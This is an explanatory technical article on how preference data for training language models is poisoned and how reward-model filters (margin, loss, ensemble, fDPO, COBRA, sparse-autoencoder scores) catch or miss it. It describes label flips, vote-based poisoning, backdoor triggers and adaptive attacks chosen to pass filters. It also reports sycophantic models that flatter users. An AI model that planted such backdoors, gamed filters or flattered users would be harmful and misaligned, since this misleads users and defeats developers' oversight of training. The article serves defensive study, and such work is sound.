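# Filtering poisoned preference data with reward models: what it catches and what passes

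## How preference data is used, poisoned and filtered

Preference data records which of two outputs a judge preferred. A language model answers the same prompt twice, or an image generator draws two pictures from one description, and the judge marks one output as chosen and the other as rejected. The prompt and its two marked outputs make up a preference pair. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs and use them late in training to align a model, that is, to bring its behaviour closer to what people want. Comparisons became common because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write it themselves.

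Few developers produce all their preference pairs in house. They also get pairs from contractors, users, public datasets and other AI models, so an outsider may gain control of some of them. Deliberately corrupting training data is called data poisoning, and a small share of bad pairs can bias a model or plant behavior that stays hidden in ordinary use. A natural defense is to screen the pairs before training, usually with a reward model, which is trained on preference pairs to score outputs higher when people prefer them. If its scores contradict the label on a pair, the developer can drop the pair.

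How well filtering works depends a good deal on whether the attacker designed the poison to evade it. Some published attacks get past a filter because it measures something the poison does not change, and a defender can respond by trying another score. Other attacks succeed because the poison was optimised to pass the filter, which puts the whole approach in doubt.

### Who marks the pairs

For years, crowdworkers were the standard judges of model outputs. Anthropic released one of the most used collections of crowdworker comparisons in 2022. Rando and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that, for every pair in this collection, a single annotator both chose the prompt and ranked the two outputs. They suggest having a second person do the ranking, so that nobody controls both steps.

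Ordinary users also supply judgments through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI used these votes as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Although no attacker was involved, the updated model was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user votes can favour agreeable answers, and the combined changes in the update weakened the main reward signal.

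The third kind of judge is another AI model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the preference data of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For 125,000 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the winning and losing answers from those written by a pool of 23 open models. Another 125,000 pairs had no judge. The developers marked the answer from Qwen3-32B as chosen and the answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected, assuming that the larger model usually writes the better answer. The remaining 10,000 pairs were conversations of several turns.

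### From a pair to a trained model

Most preference training rests on an assumption about judges that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the chance that a judge prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

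Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability. To train a reward model, a developer adjusts its scores until the recorded verdicts become as probable as possible. For a chosen output *y*_c and a rejected output *y*_r the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. The difference inside the brackets, the score of the chosen output minus the score of the rejected one, is the margin.

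Suppose a reward model scores the chosen output at 2.0 and the rejected one at 0.5. The margin is 1.5, the probability of the recorded preference is σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. A label flip swaps the chosen and rejected marks but leaves the texts unchanged. The margin becomes −1.5, the probability falls to about 0.18, and the loss rises to about 1.70. This mismatch between the scores and the label makes the flipped pair easy to spot, but it also gives the pair more weight in training. Each pair's pull on the scores is proportional to one minus the probability of its recorded preference, so the flipped pair pulls about four and a half times as hard as the original.

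Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then uses the finished reward model as a grader. The language model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (classically one named PPO, for proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

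where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. Without it the model could wander into kinds of text that the reward model never learned to score properly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of the objective above: the best possible model multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(*r*/β) and then rescales, so that the probabilities for a given prompt add up to one. They solved this relation for the score:

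$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor *Z*(*x*) sums over every possible answer, which makes it hopelessly expensive to compute. It depends only on the prompt, though, and both outputs of a pair share the prompt, so it cancels out of the margin. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the language model itself:

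$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is high for outputs that training has made more probable than they were at the start. An implicit margin of 1.5 gives the same probability of 0.82 and loss of 0.20 as before. At the first step, however, the model and its reference copy are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of about 0.69, whether its label is honest or flipped. Differences in loss appear only as the model learns. DPO also gives more weight to pairs whose labels contradict the implicit reward. Developers cannot simply remove this weighting to reduce the influence of flipped pairs, because the model can degenerate without it, as Rafailov and colleagues found.

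DPO trains the language model directly on preference pairs, so a poisoned pair affects it directly. In RLHF, a bad label must first distort the reward model, which must then steer a language model that is learning from its own answers. Rando and Tramèr observe that an attacker can supply prompts for that second step but cannot write or label the answers.

### Where preference data still enters training

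Much reinforcement learning now uses neither people's preferences nor a model of them. On mathematics and programming tasks, a program can check the result against a known solution or run tests, and the reward depends on the outcome. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves this kind of training out of its experiments on poisoned preferences because it uses no outside preference labels that could be poisoned. The paper's example is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, a rule scores them, and training favours the answers that did better than the rest of their group. The paper mentions one exception, attacks on decentralised training, where untrusted machines generate some of the answers.

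The protection comes from the checker, not from GRPO itself. GRPO needs only a number for each answer, which a reward model can supply as easily as a rule can. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), developers who switch from preference pairs to checkable tasks no longer have to manage annotator bias, but they must certify that the checker is correct and covers enough cases.

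Preference pairs are still used in current training, often one stage earlier. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), DPO and reinforcement learning as the three main parts of current recipes. OLMo 3 and its relative Tülu 3 use them in that order, with checkable rewards in the last stage. That stage does not necessarily remove what the model learned during DPO. Blank and colleagues measured how often the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, then stayed about level during training on checkable rewards.

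Open-ended work such as advice or writing has no answer key, so developers rely on learned judges to score it. The RLHF stage in *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes only the prompts from Anthropic's 2022 collection and gets all its scores from a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. A developer who follows this recipe handles no preference labels in that stage but inherits whatever the reward model learned from its own training pairs. A newer option is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria that an AI judge scores one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable tasks but make it depend strongly on the judge.

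### What attackers can do

Published attacks assume different kinds of access. In the narrowest, a dishonest annotator can only flip labels, ranking the worse output first without changing the texts. Injection is broader: the attacker writes new pairs, including the outputs and labels, and slips them into a dataset that others will use. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) points to the more than 100,000 public datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face as one opening. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker submits only prompts or outputs, and honest people label them correctly, but those labels still train the model towards the behaviour the attacker wants.

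In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with only an ordinary chatbot user's access, who can choose prompts and vote on answers but cannot write the answers. To plant false facts, fake financial news or insecure programming habits, the attacker prompts the model so that it gives the unwanted answer some of the time, and votes for that answer whenever it appears. To set an upper bound, they first injected poisoned examples directly, as 10% of a set of 2,000. The model, Zephyr-7B-beta, then picked the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of open questions, while its score on a short general-knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. With votes alone, a few hundred interactions were enough to make planted claims appear in unrelated contexts. The effect appeared with both DPO and KTO, a related method that learns from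 single up or down votes instead of pairs.

Attacks also differ in their aim. Some try to shift behaviour in general, so that the model favours a product or a political view whoever is asking. Others plant a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or some other feature the attacker has chosen. Rando and Tramèr built the first universal backdoor, whose trigger makes the model give harmful answers to any request. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, they need to measure this both with and without the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues do so, and also compare reward-model scores on ordinary prompts with those of a clean model, since a visible change in those scores would reveal the attack.

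General shifts in behaviour are hard to catch by screening pairs one at a time. One example, which nobody planted, is the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues measured in OLMo 3. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and the model did not give in to a false claim in any of them. The sycophancy came from the choice of models that wrote the answers. The large model that wrote many of the chosen answers was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one that wrote the rejected answers, and DPO transferred the difference through texts unrelated to sycophancy. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when all their labels were reversed. Blank and colleagues then tried to remove the pairs most responsible, up to 60,000 of them, using a method that traces behaviour back to training examples. This had little effect, although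 the method had worked on other behaviours.

### What filters compute

The most direct filter computes each pair's margin under a reference reward model, one trained only on data the defender trusts, and drops or relabels every pair whose margin falls below a cut-off. This is a consistency filter, which compares each label with the preference of another judge. That judge can also be a second annotator or another AI model. The filter would catch the flipped pair in the example above, which has a margin of −1.5, but it also catches honest pairs. Rando and Tramèr trained a clean reward model from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and found that it agreed with the human label on 73% of test pairs, which was about as good as anyone had managed on that dataset in 2023. At that rate, a filter that dropped every pair with a negative margin would throw out about 27% of the honest pairs.

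The trusted data is the other weak point. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, describes earlier tests of five defenses that compare incoming data with a trusted set. The defenses' performance collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned, and a single bad image among 100 made one of them worse than guessing at detection. Reward models may not react in the same way, but the results suggest that using a public dataset as the clean reference is risky.

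A loss filter needs no trusted data. The defender trains a model on the suspect pairs and drops those it fits worst. This works well on scattered flips, which contradict most of the data and keep a high loss, like the 1.70 in the example. It can miss a backdoor. If the same trigger always appears with the same kind of reversal, the model can learn the pattern, and the triggered pairs then have positive margins and low losses. Some variants therefore drop the pairs that the model fits best, or fits suspiciously early.

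Uncertainty filters measure confidence in each preference pair. In the common ensemble version, the defender trains several scorers, computes each pair's margin under every scorer, and drops the pairs whose margins vary widely. Researchers developed much of this approach to remove honest labelling errors. The spread of the margins alone is of little use for detecting a crude flip. If five scorers all give the flipped pair a margin of −1.5, the spread is zero, and a filter that checks only for disagreement keeps the pair. To catch it, the filter must also check the sign of the margin.

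Embedding filters examine where a preference pair lies relative to the rest of the data, rather than which response was preferred. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents a text or an image, and similar items usually have similar embeddings. The filter flags items that lie far from the centre of the data, stand out along one direction of variation, or have unusual neighbours. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes that such methods assume poison lies far from clean data. This may well be true of injected text, but a label flip changes neither text, so both embeddings stay the same. The filter can detect the flip only if its calculation takes into account which response was chosen and which was rejected.

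### Counting catches and false alarms

All of these methods give each pair a suspicion score, and the defender has to choose a cut-off. The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned pairs that score above the cut-off, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean pairs that do. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0.

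A filter with a respectable AUROC can still catch little of the poison in practice, because defenders use cut-offs that produce few false positives. If the suspicion scores of clean and poisoned pairs follow two bell curves of equal width, a filter with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only about 30% of the poison at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate is therefore more informative than AUROC.

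When poisoning is rare, a filter can remove many more clean pairs than poisoned ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 pairs are poisoned, a filter that catches 80% of the poisoned pairs with a false-positive rate of 5% removes 800 poisoned pairs and 4,950 clean ones, or about six clean pairs for each poisoned one. The 200 poisoned pairs it misses make up about 0.2% of the remaining data, which may or may not be enough for the attack to work. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the same filter removes 80 poisoned pairs and 4,995 clean ones, a ratio of 62 to one. Unusual prompts and minority opinions are more likely than routine requests to look suspicious, so a strict filter can also narrow the range of preferences the model learns from.

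Good filters for other kinds of data show how accurate filtering can be. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images, Han and colleagues found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test against attacks without a trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the data. That works out to a false-positive rate of about 1% or lower. Their method starts from a small set of examples that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned, which defenders of preference data seldom have.

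### Attackers who know the filter

A detection rate measures how well a filter catches the poison used in the test. If the attacker didn't know about the filter, the rate may be a poor guide to how the filter would perform against one who does. Security researchers therefore ask for tests with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2022; first version 2018) is the classic demonstration, though it predates preference training on today's scale. It tested attacks on text classifiers protected by a range of common filters, including detectors based on nearest neighbours, on training loss and on the main directions of variation in the data. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error rate of a spam detector trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a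 film review classifier from 12% to 29%. The same filters had stopped earlier attacks that were designed without taking them into account.

Koh and colleagues relied mainly on two ideas. They placed the poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbours and none looked like an outlier. They also wrote the filter into the attack as a constraint, and searched for the most damaging points among those the filter would keep. They attacked small classifiers, and although the error rates do not carry over to language models, the reasoning does.

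To pass a margin filter, a poisoned pair must have a positive margin under the reference reward model. An attacker can check this in advance if the defender uses a public reward model, as the *Rufus-Air* recipe does for its RLHF stage, and can otherwise try a similar one as a stand-in. An attacker who can only flip labels has to pick existing pairs that the reward model already ranks incorrectly, since flipping any other pair makes its margin negative. An attacker who writes the outputs is less constrained and can keep revising them until the margin is positive.

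## Filters built to remove honest labelling errors

Most filters for preference data were first built to clean up after careless or divided annotators, with no attacker in mind. Annotators often disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. Honest mistakes also tend to be scattered. One person misreads a prompt, another clicks the wrong button, and the errors pull a reward model in different directions, so the rest of the data outweighs them. Filters that assume errors are scattered, which need not be true of poison, look for pairs that the rest of the data contradicts.

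### Ten reward models vote on each pair

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same pairs from Anthropic's 2022 collection and changed only the order in which the models saw them. All ten started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a standard open model at the time. For each pair *i*, they took the margin *d* under every model *m* and computed the mean and the standard deviation:

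$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} d_{i,m}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\left(d_{i,m}-\hat{\mu}_i\right)^2}$$

The mean shows how strongly the ensemble's scores support the label, and the standard deviation shows how much the ten models' scores differ. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean, even though the models had trained on those labels. The models made only one pass through the data, which was apparently too little to memorise labels that conflicted with the rest of the data.

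Wang and colleagues checked whether the suspicious labels were wrong by having GPT-4 label a held-out set. They sorted the pairs by mean margin and split them into groups of 500. GPT-4's labels matched the human labels on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest margins and 16.4% in the group with the lowest. For pairs with a mean margin near zero, they matched on 54.4%, which is close to chance. GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases, which could explain part of this pattern.

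They then trained a fresh reward model on each tenth of the training data, again sorted by mean margin. On held-out pairs, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, the next two did about as well as guessing, and the other six did better. The top tenth did not produce the best model, because that model learned surface patterns while its training loss fell almost to zero.

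Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths made those pairs useful for training. Label smoothing, a gentler remedy, treats a label as, for example, 90% likely to be right instead of certain. Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive margin, which requires the reward model to separate two outputs more widely when the ensemble is confident about the pair. Reward models trained without flipping or smoothing did best on the original human labels, partly because they had fit the annotators' mistakes. Their accuracy swung widely on GPT-4's labels, while those trained with flipping or smoothing were steadier.

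The difference carried over to RLHF. Wang and colleagues left out the KL penalty so that any instability would show. When the reward model was trained on uncleaned data, the language model drifted quickly and erratically from its starting point late in training. With cleaned data, it drifted steadily. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, cleaning markedly improved the answers to harmful prompts and had a smaller benefit for ordinary requests.

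Nobody had attacked this dataset, so these results concern natural annotator error only, but the paper's figures allow a rough calculation of how the method would treat a modest attack. Of about 153,000 training pairs, about 38,000 have a negative mean. If an attacker flipped the labels of another 1% and all 1,530 of these pairs fell below zero, they would make up about 4% of the pairs with a negative mean. Dropping all the negative pairs would remove the attack along with a quarter of the data. Relabelling them would keep the data and undo each flip, but it would also introduce new errors. In the bottom group of 500, GPT-4 sided with the human annotator on 82 pairs, and relabelling would reverse those labels too.

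An adaptive margin could make an attack worse. If the poisoned pairs follow a pattern that all ten models learn, their mean margin will be high, and the reward model will have to separate the outputs in those pairs even more widely.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorts pairs from the same collection by training loss and compares the half with the lowest loss, the half with the highest loss and the half whose loss varied most. Reward models trained on the low-loss half converged fastest and generalised best. This supports using loss filters against natural noise, but it does not test them against flips that an attacker has chosen for their effect.

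### Disagreement and contradiction

Filtering on the mean of the margins catches different pairs from filtering on their spread. Suppose five scorers, none trained on the pair, give a clear and honest pair margins of 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7. A label flip reverses the sign of every margin, so the mean goes from 1.5 to −1.5, but the standard deviation stays at 0.14. A second honest pair has two answers of almost equal merit, and its margins are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.28.

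The table shows what happens if an uncertainty filter drops every pair with a standard deviation above 0.2 and a sign check drops every pair with a negative mean.

| Pair | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Uncertainty filter | Sign check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and clear | 1.5 | 0.14 | keeps | keeps |
| The same pair, flipped | −1.5 | 0.14 | keeps | drops |
| Honest but ambiguous | 0.1 | 0.28 | drops | keeps |

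The uncertainty filter discards an honest pair and keeps the flipped one, because the five scorers' results for the flipped pair agree strongly with each other, even though they contradict its label. Measuring a single scorer's confidence doesn't help, because that confidence is just as high after the flip as before.

Real ensembles are less regular than the example. Wang and colleagues found that the spread was smallest for pairs in the middle of the ranking and grew towards both ends, and they give three pairs as illustrations. A pair whose label was clearly right, because the chosen answer refused to give out a singer's home address, had a mean of 9.16 and a standard deviation of 0.99. A mislabelled pair about studying for a test had a mean of −5.86 and a standard deviation of 0.75. A toss-up between two similar follow-up questions about a running routine had a mean of 0.0027 and a standard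 deviation of 0.22.

A filter on the raw spread would drop the correct pair first and the toss-up last. Dividing each standard deviation by the size of the mean gives 0.11 for the correct pair, 0.13 for the mislabelled one and about 81 for the toss-up. A filter on this ratio would drop the toss-up first, but it would hardly distinguish the correct pair from the mislabelled one, because the ratio ignores the sign of the mean, which is where they differ.

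A defender can use both tests and keep only pairs with a clearly positive mean and little relative spread. This removes crude flips, but it also removes many honest pairs on which reasonable people differ.

### Comparing the chosen answer with the model's own

Some chosen answers are poor even though the rejected ones are worse. In *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) built a filter for such pairs, called fDPO. They reasoned that DPO does limited damage when it suppresses a good answer, since the model has many other good ones. They considered promoting a bad answer worse because probabilities add up to one, so making it more likely makes better answers less likely.

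The method first trains a reward model on the same preference pairs that it will later filter. At the start of each pass through the data, the language model writes its own answer to every prompt, and the reward model scores both this answer and the chosen answer in the pair. If the language model's answer scores higher, the method permanently removes the pair. DPO then trains the language model on the remaining pairs. As the language model improves, chosen answers need higher scores to stay in the dataset on the next pass.

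This filter does not use the rejected answer's score, so it does not compute a margin. If the label is flipped on the earlier pair, whose outputs score 2.0 and 0.5, the chosen answer is now the one with 0.5. When the language model's own answers score about 0.2 early in training, fDPO trains on the flipped pair. Once they reach 0.8, fDPO discards it. At the same point, fDPO also discards an honest pair whose chosen answer scores 0.5 and whose rejected answer scores −1.0, even though that pair's margin is 1.5 and the flipped pair's is −1.5.

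Morimura and colleagues tested fDPO on Pythia, a family of small open research models. In their most realistic setting, 25% of the answers were originals from Anthropic's collection and 75% were written by a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They scored the trained models' answers with a larger public reward model in place of human judges. By this measure, fDPO improved on the starting model by 1.94 points for helpfulness and 3.20 for harmlessness, compared with 1.42 and 2.66 for plain DPO. When the models were trained for helpfulness, GPT-4o preferred the fDPO model to the starting model in 62.8% of comparisons and the DPO model to the starting model in 54.3%. Two human annotators compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and preferred fDPO's 66% of the time for helpfulness and 60% for harmlessness.

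The filter's own errors are more relevant to poisoning. fDPO's recall, the share of poor pairs it removed, fell with each pass. The reward model overrated the same chosen answers every time, so those pairs stayed and made up a growing share of the data as others were removed. Morimura and colleagues also tried dropping a pair only if the answer from the model being trained outscored the chosen answer by a set margin. This made the discards more accurate, but the filter missed more poor pairs and the final model was worse.

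None of these experiments contained a wrong label, random or deliberate. The larger reward model that judged the results had also labelled every answer as chosen or rejected, so the labels were correct by construction and only the quality of the texts varied. The results therefore support using fDPO on data of uneven quality, but they don't show whether it works against an attack. The filter keeps poisoned answers that the reward model overrates, which matters most when the injected pairs contain well-written answers.

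### Judging the annotators

Another approach is to assess how far each source of labels can be trusted. Haider, Rahman and colleagues did this with COBRA, a consensus-based framework they presented in a 2025 article in *Scientific Reports*. COBRA divides annotators into groups and trains a reward model on each group's labels. It then measures how consistent and reliable the groups are, using trusted groups as a reference, and combines their rewards, giving groups that agree with the trusted consensus more influence than groups that depart from it.

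Unlike the other methods, COBRA was designed with malicious feedback in mind and tested on simulated malicious annotators. This is a harder test than natural error because the bad labels serve a common purpose. An adaptive attack, in which the annotators knew about the groups and planned around them, would be harder still.

How well the consensus of several reward models filters out bad labels depends heavily on how the dishonest annotators are distributed. Suppose 50 of 500 annotators are dishonest, and the developer splits the 500 into five groups of 100 and trains a reward model on each group's labels. If all 50 are in one group, half of that group's labels are suspect, so its reward model stands out from the other four and the consensus can overrule it. If each group contains ten of them, all five models train on labels that are 10% bad. The models may well agree with one another, and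 the consensus then includes the attacker's bias. Random assignment tends to spread the dishonest annotators evenly across groups. Grouping people by employer or recruitment channel would more often keep a coordinated team together.

Later methods estimate reliability more finely. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, presented at ICML in 2026, infers how reliable each annotator is and what the true labels probably were. During training it gives more weight to pairs on which the annotators agree. It addresses inconsistent feedback in general, and it needs multiple annotators to judge the same pairs. Many datasets lack such overlap, including Anthropic's collection, which has one annotator per pair.

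In January 2026, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues introduced TriTrust-PBRL, which learns one shared reward model and a trust value for each annotator. The annotators compare trajectories, which are records of what an agent did over time, and some of them systematically give the wrong answer. Hosseini and colleagues say that methods that only try to filter out unreliable sources fail against these annotators.

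### Looking inside the reward model

A margin reduces all the information a reward model has about two answers to one number. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) object that filters such as COBRA and fDPO rely on aggregate statistics and can overlook individual high-value labels. Their own method scores pairs by what happens inside the reward model.

Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many of them correspond to something a person can recognise, such as insulting language or a refusal. Shi and colleagues trained reward models from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each reward model's activity. For every feature *i* they added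 up its activity over all chosen answers (*h*⁺) and all rejected answers (*h*⁻), and computed a contrast:

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant *C* is the average total activity of a feature, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated the features with the strongest contrast from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept 32 of those with the top rating. On a random sample of 500 features, human raters gave the same rating as GPT-4o in over 80% of cases.

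With these features, each preference pair gets a safety score. Let Φ be the total activity of the safe features in an answer minus that of the unsafe ones, and let |*T*| be the length of the text in tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Phi(h^+)}{|T^+|} - \frac{\Phi(h^-)}{|T^-|}$$

In this formula, *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ belong to a single pair. A high score means the chosen answer is much safer than the rejected one. For example, one pair, in which the chosen answer refuses to reveal a stranger's credit card details, scores 5.88.

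Shi and colleagues dropped the pairs with the lowest scores and trained new reward models on the rest. They measured accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Dropping 4% of the pairs worked best, raising accuracy from 92.30% to 94.20% for the smaller model and from 94.86% to 96.46% for the larger one. Dropping 4% by margin instead gave 92.84% and 94.46%.

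For the smaller model, this gain is not much larger than random variation. Randomly dropping pairs gave accuracies from 91.22% to 92.97%, depending on the number dropped, and flipping a random 0.5% of the labels appeared to raise accuracy to 93.24%. The larger model's accuracy varied less under random removal, so its gain is more convincing.

The score is also biased towards refusals, because it counts them as safe. In one pair, the user asks how to poison the atmosphere of a story. The chosen answer gives writing advice, and the rejected one refuses on ethical grounds. An honest annotator would surely prefer the advice, but the pair scores −1.39. A strict cut-off would remove labels that teach a model not to refuse harmless requests.

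### The same score picks damaging flips

Shi and colleagues also tested an attack that uses the opposite end of the ranking. The attacker can flip labels, has the dataset and a reward model trained on it, and wants the new reward model to be inaccurate on safety but otherwise appear normal. Flipping the labels of the pairs with the highest safety scores achieved this. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for the larger model with 5% of the labels flipped.

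| How the attacker chose the flips | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 94.86% | 89.11% |
| At random | 93.92% | 84.64% |
| By margin | 81.08% | 54.47% |
| By safety score | 75.14% | 90.50% |

Random flips barely affected safety. Flips chosen by margin did harm, but they also sharply lowered the chat score, which a developer would notice. Flips chosen by safety score damaged safety the most and left the chat score intact. Even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which works out to about 510 pairs, they lowered safety accuracy to 86.89%. Random flips are therefore a much weaker test of a filter than chosen flips, even at the same poisoning rate.

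Shi and colleagues ran their cleaning method only on the original dataset, but the formula gives some idea of how it would treat the poisoned data. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of the score, so a pair that scored 5.88 scores −5.88 after the flip. If the defender computes the scores with a reward model and features from clean data, the most damaging flips rank lowest and are removed first. If the defender has only the poisoned data, the poisoning may have shifted the reward model and the list of safe features. An attacker who expected the filter could also flip pairs from the middle of the ranking, which would do less damage but keep the flipped pairs away from the bottom. Neither of these last two cases has been tested.

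### How steady is the verdict?

Most of these filters rely on a reward model preferring the same output regardless of its exact wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether this holds by taking pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, changing them in ways meant to preserve their meaning, and counting how often the model's preference reverses.

In one test, GPT-4o paraphrases both answers, using the reward model's gradients to target the words that most affect its scores. This continues for up to 15 rounds or until the model's ranking of the answers changes. A second test adds a cautionary phrase to the better answer and an approving phrase to the worse one, trying up to five combinations. The third inserts a known backdoor trigger into the prompt given to a reward model that Rando and Tramèr had deliberately poisoned. The table shows the results on 2,312 pairs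 from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's collection. The reversal rates count only pairs the model initially ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Correct at first | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by added phrases | Reversed by trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% | not applicable |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% | not applicable |
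| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% | not applicable |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% | 92.5% |

The added phrases are the most debatable of the three tests, because a reward model that marks down an answer carrying a warning about its own content is not obviously making a mistake. Failures on the paraphrases are harder to excuse. The Llama-based Skywork model ranked only about 37% of all the pairs correctly both before and after rewording (a calculated figure).

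*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests finished reward models and does not filter any training pairs, but its paraphrase test resembles what an attacker would do to pass a margin filter. In roughly four cases out of ten, rewording both answers made the two Skywork models prefer the worse one. An attacker could mark that answer as chosen, and the pair would pass the sign check. The method needs the reward model's weights, which are public for both models. The *Rufus-Air* recipe uses another reward model from the same series.

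The poisoned model had the highest accuracy on unaltered pairs and the lowest reversal rates for paraphrases and added phrases, probably because it had trained on data from the same collection. A defender who picked a reference reward model by these measures would have picked the one with the backdoor.

The paper also uses a sparse autoencoder to try to detect tampering. A small classifier receives the difference between the two answers' features and predicts whether a change has reversed the verdict. On the harmlessness pairs it was right 92% to 98% of the time, compared with 51% to 79% for a classifier that used the reward model's raw activity. The first classifier was less accurate on changes it had not trained on. For the Llama-based Skywork model, its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% with new phrases, and from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o.

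Repair worked best for the backdoor. Suppressing the 200 features most strongly activated by the trigger restored the correct verdict on 95.1% of triggered pairs, compared with 14.1% for 200 random features. For paraphrases on the same model, suppressing the selected features worked about as well as suppressing random ones (35.4% against 34.8%), which suggests that the effect of rewording is spread too widely to switch off.

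Both the detector and the repair relied on examples that contained the trigger, and a defender who has not yet found the trigger has no such examples to learn from. The tests on unfamiliar changes included new phrases and a new paraphraser, but no new trigger.

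## Backdoor triggers planted by annotators

An annotator who mislabels pairs at random mostly adds noise. The same number of wrong labels can do far more harm if they follow a rule, such as reversing the ranking whenever a certain word appears in the prompt. Rando and Tramèr built such an attack in 2023, and later studies reuse their setup and their poisoned models.

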